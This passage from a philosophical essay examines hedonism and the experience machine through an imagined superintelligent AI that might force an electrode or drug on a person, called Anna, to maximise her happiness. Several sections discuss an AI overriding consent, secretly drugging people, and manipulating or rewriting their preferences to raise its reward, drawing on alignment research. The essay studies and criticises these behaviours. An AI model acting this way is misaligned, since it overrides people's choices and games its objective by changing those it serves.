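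One could also deny premise 2 by taking the remark about suicide literally. The machine has to erase your memory of plugging in, and if that ended your existence, the pleasures in the tank would belong to someone else. But Bramble points out that a person plugged in by someone else while asleep has no such memory to erase, and her new life still doesn't seem best for her. Finally, a machine may be unable to supply some pleasures, such as those of love or free choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that this rejects the terms of the thought experiment, in which the machine supplies any experience you like.

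### The pill that simulates discovery

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an example closer to the imagined AI's drug. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun than real science that science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

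He supports his refusal by arguing that, to reduce all value to happiness, hedonists must show that happiness is the only consequence of each choice that counts, not just the most important one. When he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, one result is less pain, but that need not be his only reason for taking it, because he also wants to finish writing. Similarly, happiness may play a part in everything we value without being all that we value in it.

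Yudkowsky finds nothing to value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them, and he doesn't claim that discoveries or artworks have value when nobody enjoys them. Sidgwick's followers reach much the same verdict about a library on an empty planet, but Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. Neither the library, where nobody enjoys the discoveries, nor the pill, which gives the joy without a real discovery, meets both conditions.

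He adds that he values freedom, so he cares whether people reached a happy state through their own efforts. If a hidden puppet master arranged their happiness, he would think less of the outcome even if they never found out. He says this matters especially with agents powerful enough to adjust people's futures without their knowledge, and the imagined AI is such an agent.

Toby, a commenter on the post, thinks Yudkowsky answered the wrong question. Yudkowsky asked whether we *should* care about anything apart from happiness, but showed only that he *does*. Toby agrees that people aim at many things besides their own happiness. He thinks this is lucky, because people who help a lover out of love end up happier than people who help in order to be happy. But he believes that happiness is the only thing that makes a person's life go well. So he sees no contradiction in fighting to avoid the pill,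 perhaps only because of how your mind works, and still being better off if somebody slips it into your drink.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the refusal as a proof. Anna might refuse the electrode as a child refuses a vaccination, and be just as mistaken. However, the reply shows only that hedonism could be true despite our refusal. Someone could use the same reasoning to argue that we are built to love pleasure but would be better off without it. Toby therefore needs separate reasons for singling out happiness. One is that when he imagines getting the things he wants without any happiness coming from them, he no longer wants them. Another is that he thinks our lives cannot go better because of things that never affect our minds, such as what someone else does in private.

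### Arguments without a machine

Nozick disputes Toby's claim about closed doors in his 1989 book, using an example that involves no science fiction. He asks what we would wish for our children, and describes a man who is proud of his paintings, his marriage and his family. The critics and his friends only pretend to admire the paintings and snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs, and his apparently loving children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick thinks few of us would hear this and exclaim, "What a wonderful life!" The man wants to be loved, not merely to take pleasure in it, and he feels that pleasure because he thinks he is loved.

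According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shelly Kagan compares two businessmen who have exactly the same experiences. The first is successful, and his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Everyone is deceiving the second for personal gain. The two men have equal amounts of pleasure, so a hedonist must say their lives are equally good for them. Most people think the first man's life is better.

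De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that moral judgements influence how we make comparisons of this kind. A life in the real world may do some good, while a life in the tank does none, so we prefer the real one for reasons unrelated to the person's own good. This reply works less well for the businessmen, because we can suppose that both give equally to charity and run equally useful companies. We do judge that the deceivers behave badly, but the person we pity is the man they deceive.

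In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is thoroughly virtuous and one where everyone is highly vicious. He thought that anyone who compared them honestly would see that the virtuous world was better, and that pleasure was therefore not the only good.

We can compare a world of virtuous people with a world of vicious people that contains the same totals of pleasure and pain. This is hard to imagine because kind people usually make one another happier, but we can suppose that the virtuous world also has more disease. A nurse in the virtuous world sits up all night with her patients, while a nurse in the vicious world enjoys watching hers suffer. A hedonist has to call the two worlds equally good. The hedonist will probably say, as Smart said about poetry, that we admire virtue because it usually produces happiness,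 and that we can't stop admiring it in an example where it doesn't.

Ross's argument also applies more widely than the example of the deceived man. Someone could accept it and still believe that pleasure is the only thing good *for* Anna, because the virtue in the better world might improve that world without benefiting anyone in it. But the claim that the machine acts ethically depends on happiness being the only good of any kind. If virtue is also good, a machine that fills the universe with blissful minds incapable of kindness has left out something good, even if each mind has everything that is good for it.

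Another of Nozick's arguments applies directly to the AI's method of adding up Anna's happiness over the rest of her life. Suppose two lives contain the same total happiness, but one starts badly and gets steadily better while the other starts well and gets steadily worse. The AI would rank them equally. Most of us would prefer the improving life, and Nozick thinks we would give up some total happiness to have it. He concedes that we might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more happiness.

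### From what we desire to what is good

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser (2011) argues against building an AI to maximise pleasure. He begins with a stronger version of Nozick's experience machine. Scientists offer you maximal, "beyond-orgasmic" pleasure for an abnormally long life, and would launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could interfere. Most people decline. Because we can be wrong about our own desires, he also cites evidence from brain science that wanting something and enjoying it are separate processes. He concludes that we desire more than pleasure, so programming an AI to maximise pleasure will not make it safe and good for people.

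One of the first commenters noticed a gap. Muehlhauser seems to be answering someone who reasons that people ultimately desire only pleasure, that an AI should maximise whatever people ultimately desire, and that an AI should therefore maximise pleasure. The commenter agreed that this reasoning fails, but asked whether anybody had offered it as the best argument for hedonistic utilitarianism. Refuting one argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. For that, Muehlhauser's argument needs another premise:

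1. People desire things other than pleasure for their own sake.
2. Whatever people desire for its own sake is good, and an AI should promote it.
3. Therefore, an AI should not maximise pleasure alone.

All of Muehlhauser's evidence is for premise 1. A hedonist like Toby can accept that premise and reject premise 2, which is close to desire theory itself. The brain science even makes premise 2 harder to believe. If drugs can make people want something more without making them enjoy it more, as Muehlhauser reports, some of our wants look like poor evidence of what is good for us.

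The argument might work with the weaker premise that our desires are evidence of what is good, rather than what makes things good. They would be stronger evidence when nearly everyone has them and keeps them after careful thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most convincing way to understand the experience machine. If contact with reality matters in itself to most people, the best explanation may be that it really is valuable. This argument depends on there being no better explanation, which experiments can help to test.

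On another reading, Muehlhauser needs no theory of value. Someone building an AI for the public may want only results that the public will accept, and then it is enough to know that most people would hate to be launched into space in ecstasy. But this is advice about pleasing the public, and a hedonist who believes that people are mistaken about their own good has no reason to follow it.

### What people choose

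De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. He therefore asked participants to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. The McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the explanation an official gives them: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or return to their real lives. He told one group nothing about their real lives, the second that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students.

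In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) objected that De Brigard had only reversed the bias, since the machine was now the familiar option. His version is about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither is more familiar. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine always works. Weijers gave this version to 82 people and Nozick's original to 79.

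In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed that Boris has two reasons to prefer the machine, since it is just as familiar as reality and far more pleasant. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people he recruited online.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with an "experience pill", which makes people feel much better but leaves them in the ordinary world. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presents two further surveys of Americans. In one, 140 people considered a permanent place in a machine much more enjoyable than real life, where they would meet improved versions of their favourite people but nobody real. In the other, 101 people read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends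 had already gone into machines of their own.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 55% |
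| Rowland | Boris, with both lives equally enjoyable | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 surveys | Much more enjoyable private machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 surveys | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

The figures for De Brigard's experiment come from The Chronicle of Higher Education and from Rowland. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that 13 per cent chose reality, as if this were the overall result, but that figure covers only the participants for whom reality meant prison. Prison is a poor test of whether people value reality, since almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The other two results are more informative but imprecise. With 24 people in a group, a result of 50 per cent is consistent with a true figure of anywhere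 from about 30 to 70 per cent among students in general.

### What the experiments explain

Status quo bias accounts for only part of the refusals. Weijers changed Nozick's story into the Boris scenario in stages. According to his 2018 slides, removing distracting details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and making the machine as familiar as reality added another 12. The last change best isolates status quo bias, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still treats status quo bias as a challenge to Nozick's interpretation, and adds risk aversion as another.

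Some of De Brigard's participants may have chosen to stay in the machine for the sake of their relationships rather than out of habit, since leaving meant losing everyone they had ever known. Weijers's later surveys tested how much relationships matter, and the share who would plug in rose by 26 points once family and friends had left for their own machines. A hedonist can say that reality without one's friends would be lonely, and therefore less pleasant. But the private machine already offered improved copies of those friends, and most people stayed out when the real ones were still available. That is what one would expect if people care about the friends themselves as well as the pleasure of their company.

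Distrust of the machine also explains some of the refusals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Weijers's study, 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's original machine ignored some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. If all of them would have plugged in had they believed the story, the share refusing would fall from 84 per cent to about 55 per cent, still a majority. Philosophers seem no better at accepting the story's conditions. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that training protects them from these biases, and 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality showed failures of imagination, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

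Replacing the machine with a pill raised acceptance by 24 points. Part of this could be squeamishness, since swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. But the pill also removes most of Nozick's reasons for refusing, because someone who takes it still writes real novels and has real friends. The increase therefore doesn't show that people were biased against the machine, as they might have been responding to a difference that matters. The pill does take away the fit between feelings and events. If Anna took one before her father's funeral, she might know he was dead and still feel wonderful about it. Nozick would count that as a loss, since he thinks we want a life to which happiness is a fitting response.

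The pill is more relevant than the tank to judging the imagined AI, because a drug or an electrode changes how Anna feels without necessarily giving her false beliefs. About half of the people in Hindriks and Douven's study said they would take such a pill, but that doesn't mean they would want a machine to put it in their water.

Rowland's result is the best evidence that people value reality for itself. When pleasure was equal, 73 of the 81 participants chose the real life for Boris, and of the eight who did not, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the study is severely undermined because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. This matters, since a hedonist would give that answer. But people with no preference should have split about evenly between the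 two boxes, and when Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, only one person who chose reality said that it made no difference.

A harder problem for Rowland is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. Philosophers call this the freebie problem, and *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses it in connection with similar comparisons between lives that feel the same. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose reality when they give up nothing for it, because it might be worth something. So the choice doesn't show whether Rowland's participants were sure that reality matters or only thought that it might.

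Together, Rowland's and Weijers's versions of Boris suggest that most people care about reality, but many of them care more about pleasure. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism", and it is less reassuring for Anna than it sounds. It explains why nine in ten people choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant, but fewer than half do when the machine is far more enjoyable.

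### Crisp's reply

The experiments test whether people's judgements are consistent, but a judgement that stayed the same in every version of the story might still be false. Roger Crisp, a philosopher who defends hedonism, writes in the New Statesman (2025) that on Nozick's view of the good life, "you have to be in contact with reality." Crisp thinks that evolution would have made us believe this whether or not it was true, which would be a reason to distrust the belief.

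Bramble quotes his explanation that people who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive, so they understood the world better and left more descendants. People who thought accomplishment mattered in itself became better hunters, and their companions rewarded them with food and esteem. We inherited these attitudes, so the tank seems to us a bad way to live.

An evolutionary explanation doesn't always discredit a belief. Our ancestors also benefited from believing there was a cliff in front of them, because there really was one. Crisp's explanation is more damaging, because someone who loved accomplishment would have caught more deer even if accomplishment had no value beyond its results. If we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, our holding it is not much evidence that it is true.

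But the same could be said of pleasure. Animals that found sweet food and sex pleasant, and treated the pleasure as worth having, also left more descendants, and would have done so even if pleasure had no value. If Crisp's argument discredits the belief that accomplishment is good, it seems to discredit the belief that pleasure is good too. A hedonist would then have no more reason to switch on Anna's electrode than to leave it off. Bramble raises a version of this objection, saying that any theory of well-being has to rely on some intuitions and that Crisp needs to tell us which ones his argument doesn't discredit.

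Hedonists could reply that Anna seems to notice the goodness of her hot bath directly, whereas nobody finds the value of truth by examining a sensation. Evolution may explain why a hot bath is pleasant without casting doubt on the fact that pleasure feels good. This is their best reply, and it has some force, since it is much harder to doubt that agony is bad than to doubt that ignorance is. But a sceptic can say that a creature that evolved to pursue pleasure would find its goodness obvious. Even if the reply succeeds, Crisp's argument only removes some evidence against hedonism and adds none for it.

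Bramble finds it very intuitive that life in the tank would not be best, but he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake or values accomplishment in the way Crisp describes. If he is right, those attitudes cannot be the source of his intuition. Matthew Silverstein's explanation faces the same difficulty. He thinks we come to want contact with reality because this want tends to make us happy, and our intuitions about well-being then follow our wants. Bramble says that neither Crisp nor Silverstein has explained how wanting something leads to the feeling that it is good for people in general.

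Suppose Crisp is right anyway that we hate deception only because it used to be dangerous. A benevolent superintelligence would remove the danger, so Anna could safely give up her attachment to the truth. But she would first have to know that the machine was benevolent, and she could not find that out if she had stopped caring whether it deceived her.

### How much the other goods count

Even if happiness is not the only good, it might be the largest. In the earlier example, Anna's ordinary life gives her 10 units of happiness a day, and the electrode would give her 100. Suppose that her work, friendships and knowledge of the world have value of their own, that this value is added to the value of her happiness, and that the electrode would destroy all of it. Her ordinary life is then better only if these other goods are worth more than 90 units a day, which is nine times her present happiness.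 If the machine later discovers a state worth 10,000 units, these goods must be worth more than 9,990 for her ordinary life to be better.

Someone who adds up goods in this way has rejected hedonism, but may still have to approve of the electrode. If the machine can keep increasing pleasure, the pleasure will eventually outweigh any fixed value given to friendship and knowledge. For the same reason, pleasure-weighted non-hedonism gives Anna little protection. The machine that people find tempting in Weijers's story offers a life much more enjoyable than the real one, and the imagined AI could offer far more pleasure than that machine.

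Yudkowsky avoids this result because he doesn't think values simply add up. In a later post, which Carlsmith quotes in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that value is "fragile", meaning that there is more than one dimension of human value whose loss would make the whole future worthless. Without boredom, for example, we might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. Without concern for reality, we might all end up in experience machines, and without consciousness, the future could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

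Suppose the value of Anna's day is a product, like the one Smart used to explain Mill's view, of her happiness and a score for her contact with the world. An ordinary day with 10 units of happiness and a score of 5 is worth 50. Under the electrode her score is 0, so her day is worth nothing, and raising her pleasure from 100 to 10,000 makes no difference. This formula cannot be exactly right, because if Anna were in pain, her happiness would be negative, and better contact with the world would make her day worse. But it does show how one missing ingredient could remove all the value from a day.

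The experiments count against the claim in this strong form, at least as an account of what most people value. A majority thought that Boris should choose the machine when it was far more enjoyable, and they are unlikely to have recommended a life they considered worthless. Similarly, Carlsmith says that some of his friends sincerely endorse values on which endlessly repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine, is a good future. If Yudkowsky is right, these friends, given enough power to shape the future, would ruin it as completely as an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

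Carlsmith also examines the best general argument he has found for fragility. Two goals may agree in ordinary circumstances, as pleasure and a good life usually do, but diverge when a very powerful agent pursues one of them to the extreme. He does not consider the argument conclusive, because it leaves open when and why they would diverge. For pleasure, though, hedonists have already described the extreme, in Smart's electrode operators and the minimal minds that replace Anna. A non-hedonist would recognise little of a good life in either.

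Ross instead thought it likely that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue, so that virtue always takes priority. This would stop the machine from trading away people's kindness for bliss, however intense. But it also implies that no amount of happiness, for any number of people, could make up for the slightest loss of virtue, which is about as hard to believe as anything Tännsjö accepts.

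All these views give much weaker grounds for objecting to an AI that makes people happier but leaves the rest of their lives largely intact. Suppose the AI raises Anna's happiness from 10 units a day to 20 with a drug in her drinking water, and she still does her job, loves her friends, tells the truth and grieves at funerals. She has lost hardly anything that Nozick, Yudkowsky or Ross wanted to protect. Someone who still thinks she has been wronged must object to something else, such as the AI drugging her without her consent.

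## The objection from consent and desire

Anna or anyone else could believe that happiness matters most and still think that the machine wrongs her by making her happy with a drug she didn't consent to.

### Kaufman's holdouts

Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, imagines how compulsory wireheading might come about. It begins as a retirement for rich people, who save enough to pay others to look after their bodies and then plug in for good. The price falls, and charities start paying for people who can't afford it. Eventually most people work for fifteen years and plug in at 30, but a few want to stay as they are. The question is then whether the government should wire them by force.

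Kaufman recognises that using force is the better option if happiness is what matters, but he still finds the idea repellent. So he asks whether we should try to satisfy people's preferences instead of maximising their joy.

He then finds cases that count against preferences. In one, a small child points at a burning coal and insists that she wants it. Her preference is strong, but nobody should give her the coal. In another, he visits a society where pregnant women drink heavily and dismiss his warnings because "the baby doesn't care". A fetus too young to want anything has no preference that the alcohol could frustrate, yet the child may suffer the effects for years.

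Kaufman doesn't resolve the conflict. He thinks happiness matches his moral judgements better than preferences do, and well enough that the remaining mismatches may be errors in the judgements. But he admits this leaves an opening for "a very ugly paternalism".

His repugnance at forced wireheading has other possible explanations, though, and the coal doesn't count equally against all of them.

### Rights, desires and autonomy

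One explanation is that people have rights over their own bodies and minds. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", though he excluded children. Someone who believes in such rights need not think the electrode would be bad for Anna. A surgeon who operates on a patient after she has refused may save her life and still violate her rights. On this view, a larger total can't justify the operation.

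Preventing enough suffering to other people may justify overriding someone's rights, but that exception does little to justify a machine acting for Anna's own sake. In Transplant, a surgeon could kill one patient to save five others, who will die if he does nothing. But if the machine leaves Anna alone, only Anna misses out, and she has turned the benefit down. Her refusal therefore matters more than it would if the machine were acting for somebody else.

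A desire theorist has a different objection. If Anna wants to keep her brain as it is, the operation frustrates that desire, which makes her life worse in one respect. Desire theory also explains why replacing her with minimal minds would be so bad for her, because many people, as Kaufman notes, very strongly prefer not to die. But her desire to refuse the operation is only one desire among many, and satisfying enough of the others could outweigh it.

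The third possibility is that choosing one's own life is itself good for a person, and belongs on an objective list beside knowledge and friendship. On this view, Anna loses something when the machine decides for her, even if it decides as she would have. Tännsjö denies that autonomy has this kind of value. Those who think it does must still say how much, because a larger good can outweigh it in the total.

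The three objections lead to different verdicts depending on what Anna has said:

| Ground | Anna refuses | Anna agrees | Anna has never considered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | The machine must not operate, however much she would gain | It may operate, if she understands what she is agreeing to | It must ask her first |
| Desire | The operation frustrates a desire, but others may outweigh it | The operation benefits her if it serves what she wants overall | Everything depends on her other desires |
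| Autonomy | She loses this choice and probably all later ones | She makes this choice but may never make another | She loses a decision she could have made |

A person's consent may not settle whether she should have the electrode. Suppose Anna agrees because she is exhausted and wants a rest, although she also wants to finish her novel and see her son grow up. A desire theorist may advise her against it. Someone who values autonomy may do the same, because a permanently ecstatic person no longer runs her own life. Smart's imagined citizens avoided that problem because they used their electrodes only in the evenings and returned to their ordinary lives each morning.

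Desire theory gives Anna little protection if she has never heard of the drug. A drug that raises her happiness from 10 units a day to 20 might help her write her novel and enjoy her friends. She has no desire against taking it, unless she generally wants to know what she is swallowing. Only the rights objection clearly requires the machine to ask her first. We allow doctors to treat an unconscious patient without asking because she can't answer, but this exception doesn't apply to Anna, who is able to answer.

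Kaufman's fetus has no wishes and can't give or refuse consent, so a defender of rights has to appeal to something else, such as the interests of the person it will become. The machine could exploit this by wiring everyone at birth, before they had desires to frustrate. To object, a desire theorist would need to count the desires the children would otherwise have developed, and a defender of autonomy the choices they would otherwise have made.

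### What the child would want if she knew

The usual reply to the burning coal is that the child doesn't really want what she is asking for. She wants something bright to play with and doesn't know that the coal will burn her. Mill similarly says that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river.

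Philosophers have developed this reply into theories of informed or ideal preferences, which hold that what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this approach for a very powerful machine. They begin with examples of people who have desires about their own desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. An AI that served only their present desires would ignore what each of them wants to become.

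Muehlhauser and Helm's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and would act on the wishes that converged. This leaves room for moral progress, since the AI would not be stuck with the values people held when its programmers switched it on. But Muehlhauser and Helm list many unsolved problems, including which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from, how far different people's values would converge, and whether a machine could do the calculation without unacceptable harm.

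Informing Anna about the electrode is harder than informing the child about the coal. We can tell the child that the coal will hurt, and she already dislikes being hurt. To inform Anna fully, the machine might have to let her, or a simulated Anna, feel the electrode. If she then wants nothing else, it is unclear whether she has learned something about her own good or the experience has changed what she cares about. Giving somebody heroin could "inform" them in the same way. The machine could also get different answers by changing the order of Anna's experiences, such as by showing her a year of her son's childhood before the electrode instead of after it.

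Informed preferences also don't give anyone permission to use force. If the machine correctly predicts that Anna would agree to the electrode after a month of reflection, it can give her the information and wait a month. Force may be excusable when there is no time to explain, as with the man at the bridge, or when the person is too young to understand, as with the child. Neither excuse applies to an adult who could hear the machine's reasons and reply to them. If she hears them all and still refuses, ignorance alone no longer explains her refusal. Overriding her would then depend on the claim that some better version of her would disagree with her, and she could reasonably ask why that version should have authority over her brain.

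### Satisfying desires by rewriting them

A machine that aims to satisfy desires may be no safer for Anna than one that aims at pleasure, because it can raise the total of satisfied desires by creating new ones. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unmet for an hour, the injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and he will supply them for the rest of your life. You will satisfy thousands more strong desires, but hardly anyone would think he had done you a favour.

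A powerful AI could replace people's existing desires as well as add new ones. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why it might rewire people to want only to lie still. People's own desires are inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies all of them, and they often conflict with other people's desires. For example, two people who want the same job can't both have it, but any number of people can lie still. Muehlhauser and Helm also quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

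An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that preference utilitarianism, which aims at satisfying preferences rather than producing pleasure, has an advantage for programming machines because the AI won't bring about outcomes that nobody wants. The essay's examples include dictatorship, killing people for their organs, and so much happiness that everyone is bored. But the argument works only while people's preferences stay the same, and an AI could rewire everybody to want something nobody wants today, such as lying on the ground for ever.

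So the hedonist and the desire theorist have the same problem. Anna may end up motionless with a perfect score whether a machine changes what she feels or what she wants.

### Which desires should count

One can try to repair desire theory by counting only some desires. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) provide a precise way to test this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, usually treat what people want as fixed. In this paper's model, the way a person judges outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

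Write θ for the person's state of mind, a for the AI's action, and R(θ, a) for how a person in that state of mind rates that action. Leaving out the rest of the world, an AI that satisfies each desire as it arises maximises

R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Because θ₁ depends on what the AI did at the start, the AI can raise the total by changing the person who gives the ratings. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. His running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so over three or more steps the AI does best by converting him. The sum that favoured forcing the electrode on Anna also has a single loss at the start and a gain every day after it.

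Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| What the AI counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The preferences a person has at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The preferences she ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if she approves at the end |
| The preferences she started with | She may get stuck with them |
| The preferences she would have had without the AI | It cannot help her to develop better ones |
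| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| Immediate preferences only, ignoring the future | Some bad influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each with a veto | Often only inaction survives the vetoes |

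They conclude that every rule either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The results show that the obvious repairs are flawed, though they come from simple invented cases and so don't show how often a real system would go wrong.

Kaufman adopts the repair of counting only present desires in a footnote, because if future desires counted, someone could wire people by force and then justify it by how much they wanted the current to continue. The machine must also keep using the desires Anna had before it acted. If it checked her "present" desires again each morning, it would need to override her only once, since afterwards she would want the current to continue.

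But an AI that serves fixed desires can trap people in them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI recorded his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him back if he stopped believing them. The rule also doesn't prevent the AI from changing people. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI serving that ambition pushes him to become one. He comes to hate poetry, but the AI keeps him writing because his earlier self wanted to.

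Counting only informed desires would help Derek if he was simply wrong about what a poet's life is like, but he may have known all along that he would be miserable and wanted to be a poet anyway. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls informed preferences a partial solution, since they help only when someone's desires change because she has learned something. Desires can also change when a person takes up a new way of life, drifts gradually, or adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI can't decide which to serve by checking which are better informed.

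The remaining proposal is to ignore desires that come from manipulation. This seems to give the right result for Anna, since a wish that the machine installed in her brain is no evidence of what she wants. But manipulation is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep all the numbers in Bob's example and change the story so that the influence looks welcome. Suppose Bob hates his first opera and comes to love the rest. Few people would call the friend who bought the tickets a manipulator, so the pattern of satisfied desires can't be what separates manipulation from welcome influence.

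Forbidding all influence on people's desires would rule out the friend with the opera tickets as well as the AI. Giving every possible self a veto is less restrictive, because it allows any influence that all of those selves would welcome. This rule protects Anna from the electrode, because the Anna who refuses it can veto it. But a self counts as possible if the AI could bring it about, and a superintelligence could turn Anna into almost anyone, including someone who wanted only to lie still and could veto the better job. The rule would therefore allow an AI to do less as it became more powerful.

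In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that an AI can't avoid shaping desires, since every tool affects what its users notice and come to want. Schools and public health campaigns shape desires on purpose, and we often approve. So they propose conditions on how preferences may change. The changes should be coherent and grounded in accurate beliefs, and the person should endorse them on reflection. The AI should also protect her from manipulation and leave her better able to act for herself when the future is uncertain.

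If Anna can only lie still, she plainly fails the last of these conditions. The condition is sensible, but a desire theorist, who holds that getting what one wants is all that matters, can't easily explain why Anna's ability to act for herself should matter once she no longer wants to. Someone who adds the condition seems to be treating autonomy as a good in its own right.

### The hedonist's reasons for asking first

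Hedonists have their own explanation of why consent matters. People usually know more about their own lives than officials do, so forcing them tends to make them miserable. People also hate being forced, and others who hear about it fear they will be next. Mill himself defended liberty on the basis of its usefulness rather than abstract rights. A hedonist can therefore condemn nearly every case of forced treatment in history.

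Most of these reasons no longer apply if the machine's predictions are accurate. It predicts better than Anna can how each option will feel to her. It has counted any pleasure she takes in making her own decisions, and it has either counted her distress and other people's fear or avoided both by acting secretly. A hedonist who accepts all this can object to the machine acting without asking Anna only in cases where asking her would produce more happiness.

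Hedonistic engineers still have a good reason to require consent, because they may be unable to tell an accurate machine from one that is confidently wrong. Suppose that nine machines in ten would raise Anna from 10 units a day to 100, while the tenth has misread her brain and would leave her in agony at −1,000. The average change is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 1,010, a loss of 20 units a day. A faulty machine does much less damage if it needs Anna's consent and must stop when she asks, provided that it hasn't also taken away her ability to complain. The engineers should therefore give up the consent requirement only when they are sure that the machine works.

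Critics will say that this misidentifies why it is wrong for the machine to drug Anna secretly. She objects to being drugged without her knowledge, even if the machine calculates correctly. But if it makes no mistakes and is never found out, a hedonist must say that it hasn't wronged her at all.

The hedonist can reply with the example of the child and the coal. We all override children for their own good, and the gap in knowledge between Anna and a superintelligence is wider than the gap between a child and a parent. However, the child is mistaken about what the coal will do, whereas Anna may understand the electrode and want a different life. A parent also protects the child partly so that she can grow up and make her own decisions, which Anna will never do with a permanent electrode. The comparison shows that a large gap in knowledge can justify interference, but not that the gap is enough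 when the other person can understand the offer and refuse it.

### Guidance and imposition

Recent writers on alignment have tried to take well-being seriously without giving machines this kind of authority. Their proposals concern AI assistants rather than an all-powerful maximiser, but raise much the same questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that an AI should simply satisfy its user's preferences, but they don't propose maximising her welfare instead. They think a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. A good assistant isn't certain what the user wants. It respects the values behind her requests and lets those values change through reflection or choice, without manipulating them. When she faces a hard choice between very different options, it helps her understand them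 and takes no position on which is best. The imagined machine breaks nearly all of these standards, since it ranks every option by a single number and acts on the result.

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues go further towards making well-being a goal. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, criticises alignment research for concentrating on preventing harm. Its members want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, partly because satisfying preferences often fails to do so. For example, a user may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

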